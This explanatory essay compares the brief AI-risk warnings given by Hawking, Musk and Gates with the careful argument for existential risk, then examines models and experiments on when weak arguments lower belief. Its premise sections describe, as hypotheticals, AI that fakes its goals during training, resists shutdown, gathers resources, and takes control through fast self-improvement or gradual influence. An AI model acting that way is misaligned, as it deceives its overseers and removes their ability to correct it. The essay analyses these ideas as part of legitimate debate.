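# Famous people's weak warnings about AI and the dismissal of the serious argument

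## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said, and the argument behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and severely damage humanity's prospects. Discussion centres on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The idea is about as old as computing. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes two early examples. Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, the discussion stayed within a small number of computer scientists, philosophers and internet forums. It reached a mass audience in 2014, when the physicist Stephen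 Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave short public warnings. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them in January 2015.

Some writers on AI risk now consider the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates unfortunate. They say the public heard a weak version of the concern, critics rebutted it, and the serious argument went unexamined. Testing this claim requires knowing what the three men said and what the serious argument is.

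### The statements of 2014 and 2015

Musk began with a tweet dated 3 August 2014 that recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and continued, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In another tweet that day, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system). *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted both tweets. According to The Christian Science Monitor, users shared or favourited the comparison with nuclear weapons thousands of times within days.

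On Friday 24 October, according to Silicon Republic, Musk was speaking at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he guessed that AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" and was inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out.

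Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI to the BBC on 2 December 2014. The interviewer had asked about an upgrade to the software that Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, used to speak. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. His reason, which later quotations often omit, was that such an AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete".

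During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. He expected machines to do a lot of jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected them to be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported his answer the same day, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* also included the question.

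These remarks were a tweet, two answers to audience questions, and a reply to an interviewer who had asked about something else. None was a prepared argument. But Hawking had already signed a longer article, published in The Independent in the spring of 2014, with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They describe how existing systems could lead to machines that repeatedly improve their own design, imagine such machines outsmarting financial markets and out-manipulating human leaders, and complain that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem. They write that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The headline credited only Hawking, leaving out Russell, the one AI specialist among the four.

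### The careful argument in four premises

The careful argument is the case for AI existential risk stated as premises that a reader can examine one at a time:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Those goals may differ from ours.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed.

If all four hold, advanced AI could deprive humans of what they need to survive, or of control over the future, without anyone intending it.

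The argument has no official version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they would like to answer their critics but can find "no standard argument to respond to". The complaint is fair, and the versions differ in strength. The version in *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, needs only the premises that a superhuman AI could pursue any kind of goal and that some goals might require destroying humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines a much stronger version in order to attack it, in which the goals of such systems will probably lead to outcomes about as bad as an empty universe. The four premises above fall between these two versions in strength. Because they are worded with "may" and "could", they support the conclusion that there is a risk but do not establish how large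 it is.

Companies have a reason to build AI systems with goals, because a system that can take an objective and work out the steps saves its owner the trouble of planning. Training may also produce goal-seeking that nobody intended. Coherence arguments add a more theoretical reason: a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so it has some reason to remove the inconsistencies. Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers too much. At one extreme is the utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a score U and always takes the action with the highest expected score, the sum of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome). Such a system would use any available means to raise the score. But the calculation is intractable, so every real system falls short of it, and some, such as a thermostat, fall very far short. In between, Grace imagines machines that reliably tidy a house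 through a huge stock of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") and never look for a new way to tidy it. Pressure towards coherence also need not make a system more coherent. Something that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas level with oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples can change one of those rankings and remain just as inconsistent. Grace was writing in August 2022, and companies have since put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks. That weakens the suggestion that demand might stay with systems that only transform text or pictures, but it does not settle how close to a maximiser a useful agent has to be.

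The second premise is that the goals may differ from ours, because it is hard to write down what people want and to get a machine to adopt it. An AI told to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for years and then, with enough influence, pursue revenue in ways that wreck everything else. Training by example uses a finite set of examples, so the goal the system learns may only approximate the intended one. Worse, a system might learn a quite different goal, understand that it is in training, and act as its trainers wish until it is free to do otherwise. One objection is that people's values also differ, and few would call it a catastrophe if a somewhat different person's values shaped the future. Grace calls the gap between human and machine values *d* and asks why it must be large, given how well AI learns other complicated things. Image generators trained on photographs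 of faces, for example, almost never leave out the nose. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine that nearly understands our values would kill us because of the small difference that remains. It has little force against a system that fakes its goals in training, and Grace grants that in that case *d* could be almost anything.

Newcomers to the subject tend to find the third premise the oddest, and most of the argument depends on it. The premise is that a machine can seek power or survival without valuing them. Whatever its goal, it will achieve less if someone switches it off, and more if it has more money, energy and computing hardware. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these tendencies as basic drives of advanced AI. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only purpose is to make paperclips ends up using every available atom, including those in people. Grace has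 a gentler example, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied by making everything a red cube, but they come into conflict once their projects need the same limited energy. The objection is that this reasoning requires long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to go away and build up wealth to invest in better chess. If AI systems mostly have goals that expire at the end of the task, they have little reason to gather resources beyond it. Much then depends on whether developers train systems for long projects, or whether long-term goals arise without anyone asking for them.

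Grace's outline describes two ways AI could take control from humans. In one, an AI becomes overwhelmingly capable in a short time, perhaps by improving itself, and quickly defeats humanity. In the other, many AI systems do better than people at acquiring money and influence over many years, until humans no longer decide much. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports Bostrom's comparison with people and gorillas, both primates, one of which now controls the other's fate. The natural reply is that humans would see trouble coming and step in. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, an academic paper that reconstructs the sceptics' case, calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The argument is stronger against a slow, visible takeover by machines that people can still switch off than against a system that hides its aims or one on which an economy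 already depends.

Another objection is that the argument requires several things to all be true. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, borrowed a chain of ifs from the engineer Alan Winfield: if we build human-equivalent AI, if it fully understands how it works, if it then improves itself into a superintelligence, if that starts to consume resources, and if we fail to pull the plug, then we may have a problem. The whole chain is less probable than its least probable step. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the product is about 0.59; at 0.5 each, it is about 0.03. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the risk is small, because the result depends on the probabilities chosen. The objection also assumes that disaster can come only through self-improvement,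 which the gradual route does not require.

### How the famous statements compare

| Statement | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's tweet, August 2014 | A comparison of scale; the name of a book that makes the argument | All four premises |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | The thought that makers may overrate their control; a call for oversight | What the AI would be trying to do, and why that would harm anyone |
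| Hawking's interview, December 2014 | Self-improvement, and humans unable to keep up | Goals of any kind |
| Gates's Reddit answer, January 2015 | A rough order of events; agreement with Musk | All four premises, beyond a hint that great intelligence is itself a concern |
| The article by Hawking and three colleagues, spring 2014 | Self-improvement, examples of superhuman ability, the problem of control | What goals an AI would have, and why they would lead it to take resources |

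The five statements convey that AI may become very powerful and hard to control, which is roughly the fourth premise. As the right-hand column shows, none of them explains why a powerful machine would do anything to hurt us, not even the newspaper article, which is much the best of the five. Listeners have to supply a reason themselves, and the one they know from films is malice.

Hawking gave a fuller argument in October 2015, in Reddit answers reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher had written to him that the press presented his views as a belief in "evil AI", and that students kept bringing up the Terminator in class. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people, and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and if those goals were not aligned with ours we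 would be in trouble, much as ants are when someone with no ill will towards them floods their hill for a hydroelectric scheme. A biologist objected that competition for resources is a product of natural selection and that a machine need not share it. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could have any goals at all, then gave Omohundro's reason why it would probably seek survival and resources anyway. Although Hawking is known for one of the most famous soundbites about AI risk, these answers contain nearly the whole careful argument. He did, however, assume that the AI would have goals, and he did not discuss whether people could switch it off.

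A naive statement is a public warning that gives no mechanism for the harm, or gives one that careful proponents reject, such as machine malice. The label applies to the statement and not the speaker, because the same person's words can be naive or not depending on how much of them is quoted. Musk's tweet and Gates's answer are both naive, although the tweet recommends a book that is not. Musk's demon remark is also naive. Taken literally, it relies on an evil will, and even as a figure of speech for overconfidence it doesn't say what would go wrong. Hawking's full BBC answer is incomplete but not naive, because it gives a mechanism that many careful proponents accept, runaway self-improvement. Shermer quoted only the words about the end of the human race, and that shortened version is naive because it leaves the mechanism out.

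### The claim under test

Debate quality means how far each side addresses the other's strongest premises, attributes views accurately and answers replies. A debate can attract attention and money, such as the $10 million Musk gave for AI safety research in January 2015, while neither side addresses the other's arguments. The standard applies to both sides. Shermer's article does well where he passes on Winfield's chain, which engages with the structure of the argument. It does badly where he suggests that a computer must have emotions to "want" anything, since the careful argument needs only a system that steers towards an outcome. Hawking's exchange with the biologist does well, and Musk's demon remark does badly.

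The claim that the famous warnings lowered debate quality and buried the serious case has four links:

1. The weak statements were made.
2. They crowded out better ones.
3. Audiences judged the whole case by them.
4. The careful argument was therefore ignored.

One version of the worry appeared about a year after the MIT talk, when Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears* predicted that Musk's remarks would become "more fodder to bicker over", with each camp defending its position and nobody getting nearer the truth. This complaint is about tribalism, and it could be right even if many people went on to read Bostrom.

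The record above establishes the first link, with the reservation about Hawking. The second link requires evidence that the soundbites displaced the better texts. Their fame doesn't prove this, because the better texts might have had no audience without them. Musk's tweet advertised one of those texts, and Emerj's own article credits his celebrity with getting the subject out of obscure corners of the internet. Khatchadourian explained the low level of the discussion differently. He said that both sides appeared in caricature because the discussion took place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals.

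The third link is a claim about what people were thinking, and there is a rival account of that too. Alexander recalls in Slate Star Codex that when he took up the subject in about 2007, the usual response was to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken, the response became that no real experts believed it. People who argued that way were judging the person presenting the argument, and they would have given Musk the same reply even if he had stated all four premises flawlessly.

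The "therefore" in the fourth link holds only if the careful argument would have had a better hearing without the weak statements. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was raising the issue with colleagues at the time, remembers in *Diary of a Doomer* that they dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and Russell as a relic of "good old fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning. Krueger takes a side in this debate, and these are one person's memories. But if they are typical, many researchers had reasons for not listening that had nothing to do with what Hawking, Musk or Gates said.

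## When a weak argument is a reason to doubt the conclusion: formal models

The third link in the claim under test is that audiences judged the whole case for AI risk by weak public statements of it. In some circumstances this can be sound reasoning, even though a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may reasonably think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before hearing the witness, since a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, and some have built formal models of when a rational listener should reason this way.

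### Faint praise

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, begin with a reference letter. James has applied to study mathematics at university, and his maths teacher writes that he is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, yet most readers will think less of James. This is a puzzle for Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e)

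Here h is the hypothesis (James is a good mathematician), e is the evidence, and P(h|e) is the probability of h given e. If e is more likely when h is true than when it is false, learning e can only raise the probability of h, so even faint praise should never lower it.

The solution is to count what the teacher left out as evidence too. A source can assert something, deny it, or not mention it, and Harris and colleagues give the last possibility its own symbol, n, for "nothing". The reader of the letter has learned n about James's mathematics and should update on that:

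P(¬h|n) = P(¬h) × P(n|¬h) / P(n)

Belief in James's ability falls whenever silence is less likely if he is good at maths than if he isn't, or P(n|h) < P(n|¬h), where ¬h means that h is false. This holds for a teacher who knows James's work, wants to help him and will not lie, because such a teacher would mention any talent and would otherwise praise his manners. A tutor who meets James once a term and knows nothing about his maths would be silent either way, so that silence is uninformative. If a referee likes to pass on bad news, silence is even mildly reassuring.

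How much we can infer from a source's silence depends on how complete the source is, which Harris and colleagues call its epistemic closure. Their example is a railway timetable. If it lists no Oxford stop for the 12:45 from Cardiff to London, a reader can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Most sources are less complete. Someone who can't find a red sock after searching the whole house can be nearly certain that it is lost, but only fairly sure after checking just the drawer and the washing machine.

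To test the model, the researchers gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional application from James and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether Newcastle University should accept him for mathematics. The students then read a reference and rated him again. The weak reference stated that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. Ratings fell significantly when it came from his maths teacher and did not reliably change when it came from the tutor. Another group first read a strong reference from the teacher, which praised his critical analysis of proofs, and for them the remark about punctuality raised the rating further. They already knew about his ability, so they had no silence to interpret. (Weak arguments can still drag down a strong one in other settings, as experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* found.)

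The comparison between teacher and tutor matters most for the AI case, but it is the least secure of these results. It was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The students also estimated how likely each referee would be to stay silent about James's ability. Of the 62 who read only the weak reference and gave estimates, 58 thought silence less likely if he was good than if he was not. Those 58 must include most of the students who read the tutor's reference, yet that group's ratings of James hardly changed. The inequality therefore gives the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. Ratings calculated from the students' own estimates correlated with their actual ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the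 variation unexplained.

### The listener who expects a salesman

A letter of reference comes with a convention that the referee will say the best thing available. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, treat that expectation as a quantity that can vary from one listener to another. Their model has three parts. A literal listener takes every statement at face value. A speaker chooses what to say by predicting the literal listener's reaction, and gives each possible statement u a score:

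U(u) = informativeness + β × persuasiveness

Informativeness is how far the statement moves the listener toward the truth, and persuasiveness is how far it moves the listener toward the speaker's preferred conclusion. β measures how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the statement to infer which states of the world would have led such a speaker to choose it. When β is zero, the pragmatic listener has no agenda to correct for. As β grows, the listener increasingly expects the speaker to give the best evidence they have, so a weak statement becomes a sign that nothing better exists.

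Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant earns money if the judge answers "longer" and the other if the judge answers "shorter", and the judge knows this.

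Suppose the "longer" contestant shows a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick is slight evidence for "longer", because if the other four average five inches, as expected by chance, all five average 5.2. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches. If every whole-inch length is equally likely, the expected average is then about 3.8. So whether the stick is evidence for or against "longer" depends on how the judge thinks the contestant chose it.

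The experiment had 723 participants from an online panel, after exclusions. They first saw an example set of sticks (2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches) and said which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge, saw a first stick, and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. That stick ranged from barely favourable to the contestant's side (six inches for "longer", four for "shorter") to the best possible.

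| What participants expected | Number | Mean belief in the contestant's side after the weakest favourable stick |
|---|---|---|
| The contestant shows the strongest stick first | 485 (67%) | 34.7 |
| The contestant may show a weaker stick first | 238 (33%) | 50.1 |

The weak stick moved people against the contestant only if they had expected the strongest stick. The others did not move in either direction. The experiment was a pre-registered repeat of an earlier one with 708 participants, in which the corresponding figure for those who expected the strongest stick was 37.5.

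This is good evidence that expectations about the speaker go together with the effect, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because the researchers measured the expectations and did not manipulate them. The two groups might have differed in something else, such as attention, although they did about equally well on checks for consistent answers. Another possible explanation is that listeners hold any argument to a minimum standard, whoever makes it, and count anything below that standard as negative. Barnett and colleagues found that their model fitted best when it took account of each participant's expectations, but its lead over this rival was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The difference between the two groups is stronger support for their model, because the rival does not predict it.

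The inference is also unusually safe in the game because the judge knows that the contestant has seen every stick, wants to win, and can show any of the five. None of this was clear when Hawking answered a BBC question about his speech software. Barnett and colleagues add that a shrewd speaker may hold back the strongest evidence to avoid seeming biased. A public figure who worries about sounding like a crank could do the same, in which case a mild statement would not mean that they had nothing stronger to offer.

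### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a strong argument for some claim exists. If it exists, a speaker knows it with probability k, and a speaker who knows it gives it. Otherwise the speaker gives a weak one. The listener hears a weak argument.

If the strong argument exists, the chance of hearing a weak one is 1 − k. If it doesn't exist, the chance is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the strong argument exists is now

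0.5 × (1 − k) / [0.5 × (1 − k) + 0.5 × 1] = (1 − k) / (2 − k)

For an expert with k = 0.9, this probability is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. For an outsider with k = 0.1, it is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. A weak argument therefore comes close to refuting the conclusion when it comes from the expert, but barely changes the listener's belief when it comes from the outsider.

The result changes if the listener hears the expert's argument through a reporter who passes on the strong version only 20% of the time and otherwise reduces it to a weak one. If the strong argument exists, the chance that it reaches the listener is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the chance of hearing a weak one is 0.82. After hearing a weak argument, the listener should therefore put the probability that the strong one exists at 0.82/1.82, or 45%. Ignoring the reporter would give 9%.

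One reply is that the public heard many people, and surely one of them would have given the strong argument if it existed. Having more speakers does strengthen this inference. If twenty outsiders speak directly to the listener, and each independently has a 0.1 chance of knowing the strong argument, the chance that none of them gives it is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The probability that it exists then drops from 50% to 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, so hearing from all twenty is almost as informative as hearing from one expert.

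This depends on the speakers' arguments reaching the listener independently. Suppose instead that all twenty pass through the same filter, such as a news format with room for one sentence, and that there is only a 20% chance that the format lets strong arguments through. If it doesn't, all twenty speakers will sound weak whatever they know. The chance of hearing twenty weak arguments when a strong one exists is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.82, and the listener's probability that a strong one exists should be back at 45%. Even with unlimited speakers, that probability cannot fall below 0.8/1.8, or 44%, because there is still an 80% chance that the filter blocks strong arguments from all of them.

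| Who the listener hears giving weak arguments | Chance that a strong argument would have got through, if it existed | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, directly | 90% | 9% |
| One outsider, directly | 10% | 47% |
| One expert, through a reporter | 18% | 45% |
| Twenty independent outsiders, directly | 88% | 11% |
| Twenty outsiders, each through a separate reporter | 33% | 40% |
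| Twenty outsiders, all through one filter | 18% | 45% |

The middle column determines the last one. Dismissal is sound only if the speaker would probably have known the best argument and the listener would probably have heard it. The chance of the argument reaching the listener has to be two in three just to lower the listener's confidence from 50% to 25%, and nearly nine in ten to lower it to 10%.

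A speaker may know a strong argument and still not give it on a particular occasion. Hawking's earlier article in The Independent and his later Reddit answers suggest that he was at least partly informed, but the BBC interview gave him little room to present an argument. If an expert who knows a strong argument would fit it into such a short answer only 30% of the time, the 90% in the first row of the table falls to 27%, and the probability that the argument exists is 42%.

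Even a sound dismissal has two further limits. The calculation estimates whether a strong argument exists, but a claim can be true without one. Suppose the claim about AI has a probability of 60% if there is a strong argument for it and 10% if there isn't, which makes 35% to start with. The expert's weak argument then lowers it to about 15%, and the outsider's to 34%. No number of weak arguments can lower it below 10%, because they only reduce the probability that a strong argument exists and are not evidence against the claim itself.

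The other limit is that the inference is a substitute for looking for a better argument. Someone who has read a strong argument and is 99% sure that it is strong should still be about 91% sure after hearing an expert give a poor one. Someone who read Musk's tweet in August 2014 did not have to guess from it whether a better argument existed, because it named a book meant to contain one. The book might have disappointed them, but they would have learned far more from it than from the tweet.

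### Would the public have heard?

Philosophers have studied the same inference as "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, adopt Sanford Goldberg's account, which sets five conditions for relying on the inference: a source covers the subject, its coverage is reliable, enough time has passed for a report to appear, the source has been silent, and a report would have reached the listener. They also accept Axel Gelfert's point that news often travels along a chain, from a reporter in the field to a global agency to a national one, so a good source at the start doesn't help if the information stops halfway.

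A column in the Illinois Times gives an example of the inference going wrong. The columnist told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, and the friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had attracted little coverage. The columnist contrasts this with a fan who hears nothing about a star player being traded and rightly concludes that it hasn't happened, because sports reporters cover trades thoroughly. In 2014 the premises about machine goals were more like the poverty figures, at least for someone who followed the subject through short news items. None of the famous statements reported that year explained why an AI's goals would lead it to do harm. Readers of Bostrom or Omohundro would have seen an explanation.

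Economists have reached a similar result about sellers. If buyers know that a seller has information about a product, they should treat silence as bad news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that this suspicion is misplaced when the seller may have no information and cannot prove it. But sellers with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones. In arguments about AI, "He is only a physicist" and "the newspaper cut the good part" are legitimate excuses for a weak statement, but they are equally available to a movement that has no good argument. This is why the 45% figure in the worked example is below 50%. Such excuses make a weak argument count less against its conclusion, but they never make it count in favour.

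People also don't reliably draw this inference when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. So it would be wrong to assume that everyone who heard Musk's demon remark inferred that there was no better argument. Some may have been too trusting, and others may not have thought about it at all.

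### Poor judgement as evidence

So far a weak argument has counted against a claim only by suggesting that no strong argument exists. A sceptic can also accept that a strong-looking argument exists and still count the weak ones against it. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a forum post written with AI risk in mind, argues that people who offer a really unreasonable argument have shown that they judge arguments badly, so their best argument is more likely to have a flaw that the listener hasn't spotted. They have also shown that they are willing to persuade by faulty means. According to the post, turning a complicated thesis into a social movement will lower the average quality of the arguments for it, and its opponents may soon look like the reasonable side even if the best arguments for it are very good.

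Experiments support the first step, from a bad message to less trust in its source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave people claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and found that unexpected claims lowered people's trust in whoever made them. Bayesian models predict this, but in these models the second step, from less trust to less belief, need not follow. In one model from the paper, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and its source a 50% chance of being reliable. When the source asserts the claim, the listener's trust should fall to about 17%, while belief in the claim should rise to 25%. The source's unreliability weakens its support for the claim but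 doesn't count against the claim. For belief to fall, the listener has to think that the source tends to be wrong, as when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another, and a second model allows for such sources.

The experiments concern implausible claims, which are easy to confuse with the bad arguments the sceptic has in mind. A listener who already finds human extinction by AI absurd will think less of the judgement of anyone who predicts it, however well that person argues. If the listener then cites the speaker's poor judgement as a further reason to find extinction absurd, they are counting the same doubt twice. A fault in the argument is independent evidence only if the listener could identify it without a view on the conclusion, as they could with a missing step or a false statement about how the technology works.

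A fault of that sort counts substantially against the good argument only under two conditions. First, the people who made the bad argument must have helped make or check the good one. Musk did not write *Superintelligence*, so if his demon remark shows poor judgement, it reduces the value of his recommendation but is little evidence against Bostrom's reasoning. The remark would be more damaging if Bostrom had made it, or if researchers in the field had heard it and approved. Second, the listener must be unable to check the good argument fully. Anyone can examine the step from "this machine has a goal" to "being switched off would frustrate it", but claims about what training does to an AI system are harder for a layperson to verify, so the judgement of the people making them properly counts.

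The bad arguments must also be a fair sample. Suppose 30% of a careful community's public statements are poor, compared with 60% of a careless one's, and a listener thinks a community is equally likely to be either kind. If a statement picked at random is poor, the listener's probability that the community is careful should fall from 50% to 33%. But if someone picked the worst of a hundred statements, it would almost certainly be poor whichever kind of community produced it, so the probability should stay at 50%. One commenter on the forum post notes that a movement's adversaries will draw attention to the most objectionable thing any member says.

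The same allowances apply to critics of the AI argument. Shermer's suggestion that a computer would need emotions to want anything is a weak objection, but he is a magazine publisher and had no special reason to know the best ones. His objection is therefore little evidence that good ones do not exist, and Grace's essay contains several.

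## Experiments on weak arguments

A formal model shows when a weak argument should count against its conclusion, but real listeners may not follow the model. Psychologists have tested how people respond to a weak argument on its own, beside a strong one, or some time before a strong one. People met arguments about AI in all three ways. Some saw only Musk's tweet, some read articles that quoted both Musk and Bostrom, and some laughed at the demon remark in 2014 and came across the careful argument later.

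### A weak argument on its own

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, named the weak evidence effect in 2011. Medical Xpress' *No news is better news* (2011) describes one of their questions. Participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. Those who read about the credit gave lower estimates than the others, although people who saw the credit by itself rated it as evidence for more such cars.

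The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the five experiments, participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on a prediction and get $30 if it came true. On average, the gamble pays better for anyone who gives the prediction more than a one in three chance. In one experiment, the prediction was that milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date, and the weak evidence was that the power had been off for 30 minutes. In the other, the prediction was that Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), was that the Denver Post had endorsed a Republican in a close Colorado race. In both experiments, people who saw the evidence were less willing to gamble.

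Fernbach and Sloman think that people given a weak reason concentrate on it and forget the others. Someone who hears nothing about the Denver Post thinks of their own reasons why Republicans might win, which are probably better. Barnett and colleagues instead propose that listeners infer the speaker has nothing stronger. If Fernbach and Sloman are right, weak evidence only does damage when people already had better reasons. Few people in 2014 had given much thought to why AI might be dangerous, so Musk's tweet would have made few of them forget a better reason. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the tweet could have lowered belief that AI is dangerous even among people who had never considered the question.

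Sloman also suggested that people might undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. If so, critics who kept citing Musk's demon remark could have produced the effect themselves, whatever else he or anyone else had said.

### Weak arguments beside a strong one

The dilution effect is the finding that adding weak arguments to a strong one can make it less persuasive. Magdalena Obermaier and Thomas Koch, communication researchers in Germany, tested for this effect in the four experiments of *The paradox of argument strength*. Participants read an invented text in favour of a project and then rated the project on a five-point scale, where 5 was the most favourable.

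| Study | Strong argument alone | Strong argument with others | Other arguments alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: cultural centre, three weak arguments | 3.88 (50 people) | 4.22 (50) | 3.49 (53) |
| 1b: railway line, three weak arguments | 3.75 (57) | 3.47 (58) | 2.70 (57) |
| 2: swimming pool, four weak arguments | 4.32 (62) | 4.04 (56) | Not tested |
| 3: health check, three clearly weak arguments | 3.56 (45) | 3.11 (42) | Not tested |
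| 3: health check, three moderate arguments | 3.56 (the same 45) | 4.07 (36) | Not tested |

In Study 1a, a local politician argued on Facebook for renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that insulation and a new heating system would cut energy use and air pollution. The weak arguments were an extra window, indirect lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles, and adding them helped the case. In Study 1b, a politician told a newspaper that a new railway route would save passengers 30 minutes. Adding that the line would be straighter, quieter and smoother hurt the case.

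Obermaier and Koch looked for an explanation in the participants' ratings of the arguments' strength. In Study 1a, the supposedly weak arguments averaged 3.21 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint, and the strong one averaged 4.22. In Study 1b, the weak arguments averaged only 2.82 and the strong one 4.13. Perhaps moderately good arguments add to a case and only clearly weak ones dilute it. (Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller gap for Study 1a, which fits this explanation even better.) But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the two studies also differed in topic, so they ran two more.

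Study 2 used four arguments that students had rated between 2.13 and 2.43, such as removing scratches from the tiles at a swimming pool. Support fell, as predicted. Study 3 is a better test because it compared both kinds of argument on one topic, an annual health check for young adults. The strong argument was early detection of heart and metabolic disease. Support fell when the text also mentioned a free video about cholesterol, a glimpse of hospital life and a break from routine. It rose when the text instead mentioned dietary advice, an analysis of emotional stress and savings for the health system.

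The three drops are modest, between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The drop in Study 1b is less certain than the others. The researchers used one-tailed tests, and a two-tailed test on their published figures for that study gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drops in Studies 2 and 3 are statistically significant with either test.

The researchers explain the drops as "averaging", meaning that readers judge a case by the average quality of its arguments. That can't be quite right, because the moderate arguments in Study 3 were also weaker than the strong one and should have lowered the average too. Barnett and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that readers hold arguments to a minimum standard. This fits better because only the clearly weak arguments would fall below the standard.

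In Study 1b, the weak arguments reduced the strong argument's effect by 0.28 points, but adding the strong argument to the weak ones still raised support by 0.77 points. The weak arguments always came first, which is also the order in which many people heard the arguments about AI. If people respond to arguments about AI as they did to arguments about a railway line, the careful argument would have been somewhat less persuasive after a naive statement but still well worth making. None of the four studies included people who read no arguments, so they can't show whether a weak argument is better or worse than none.

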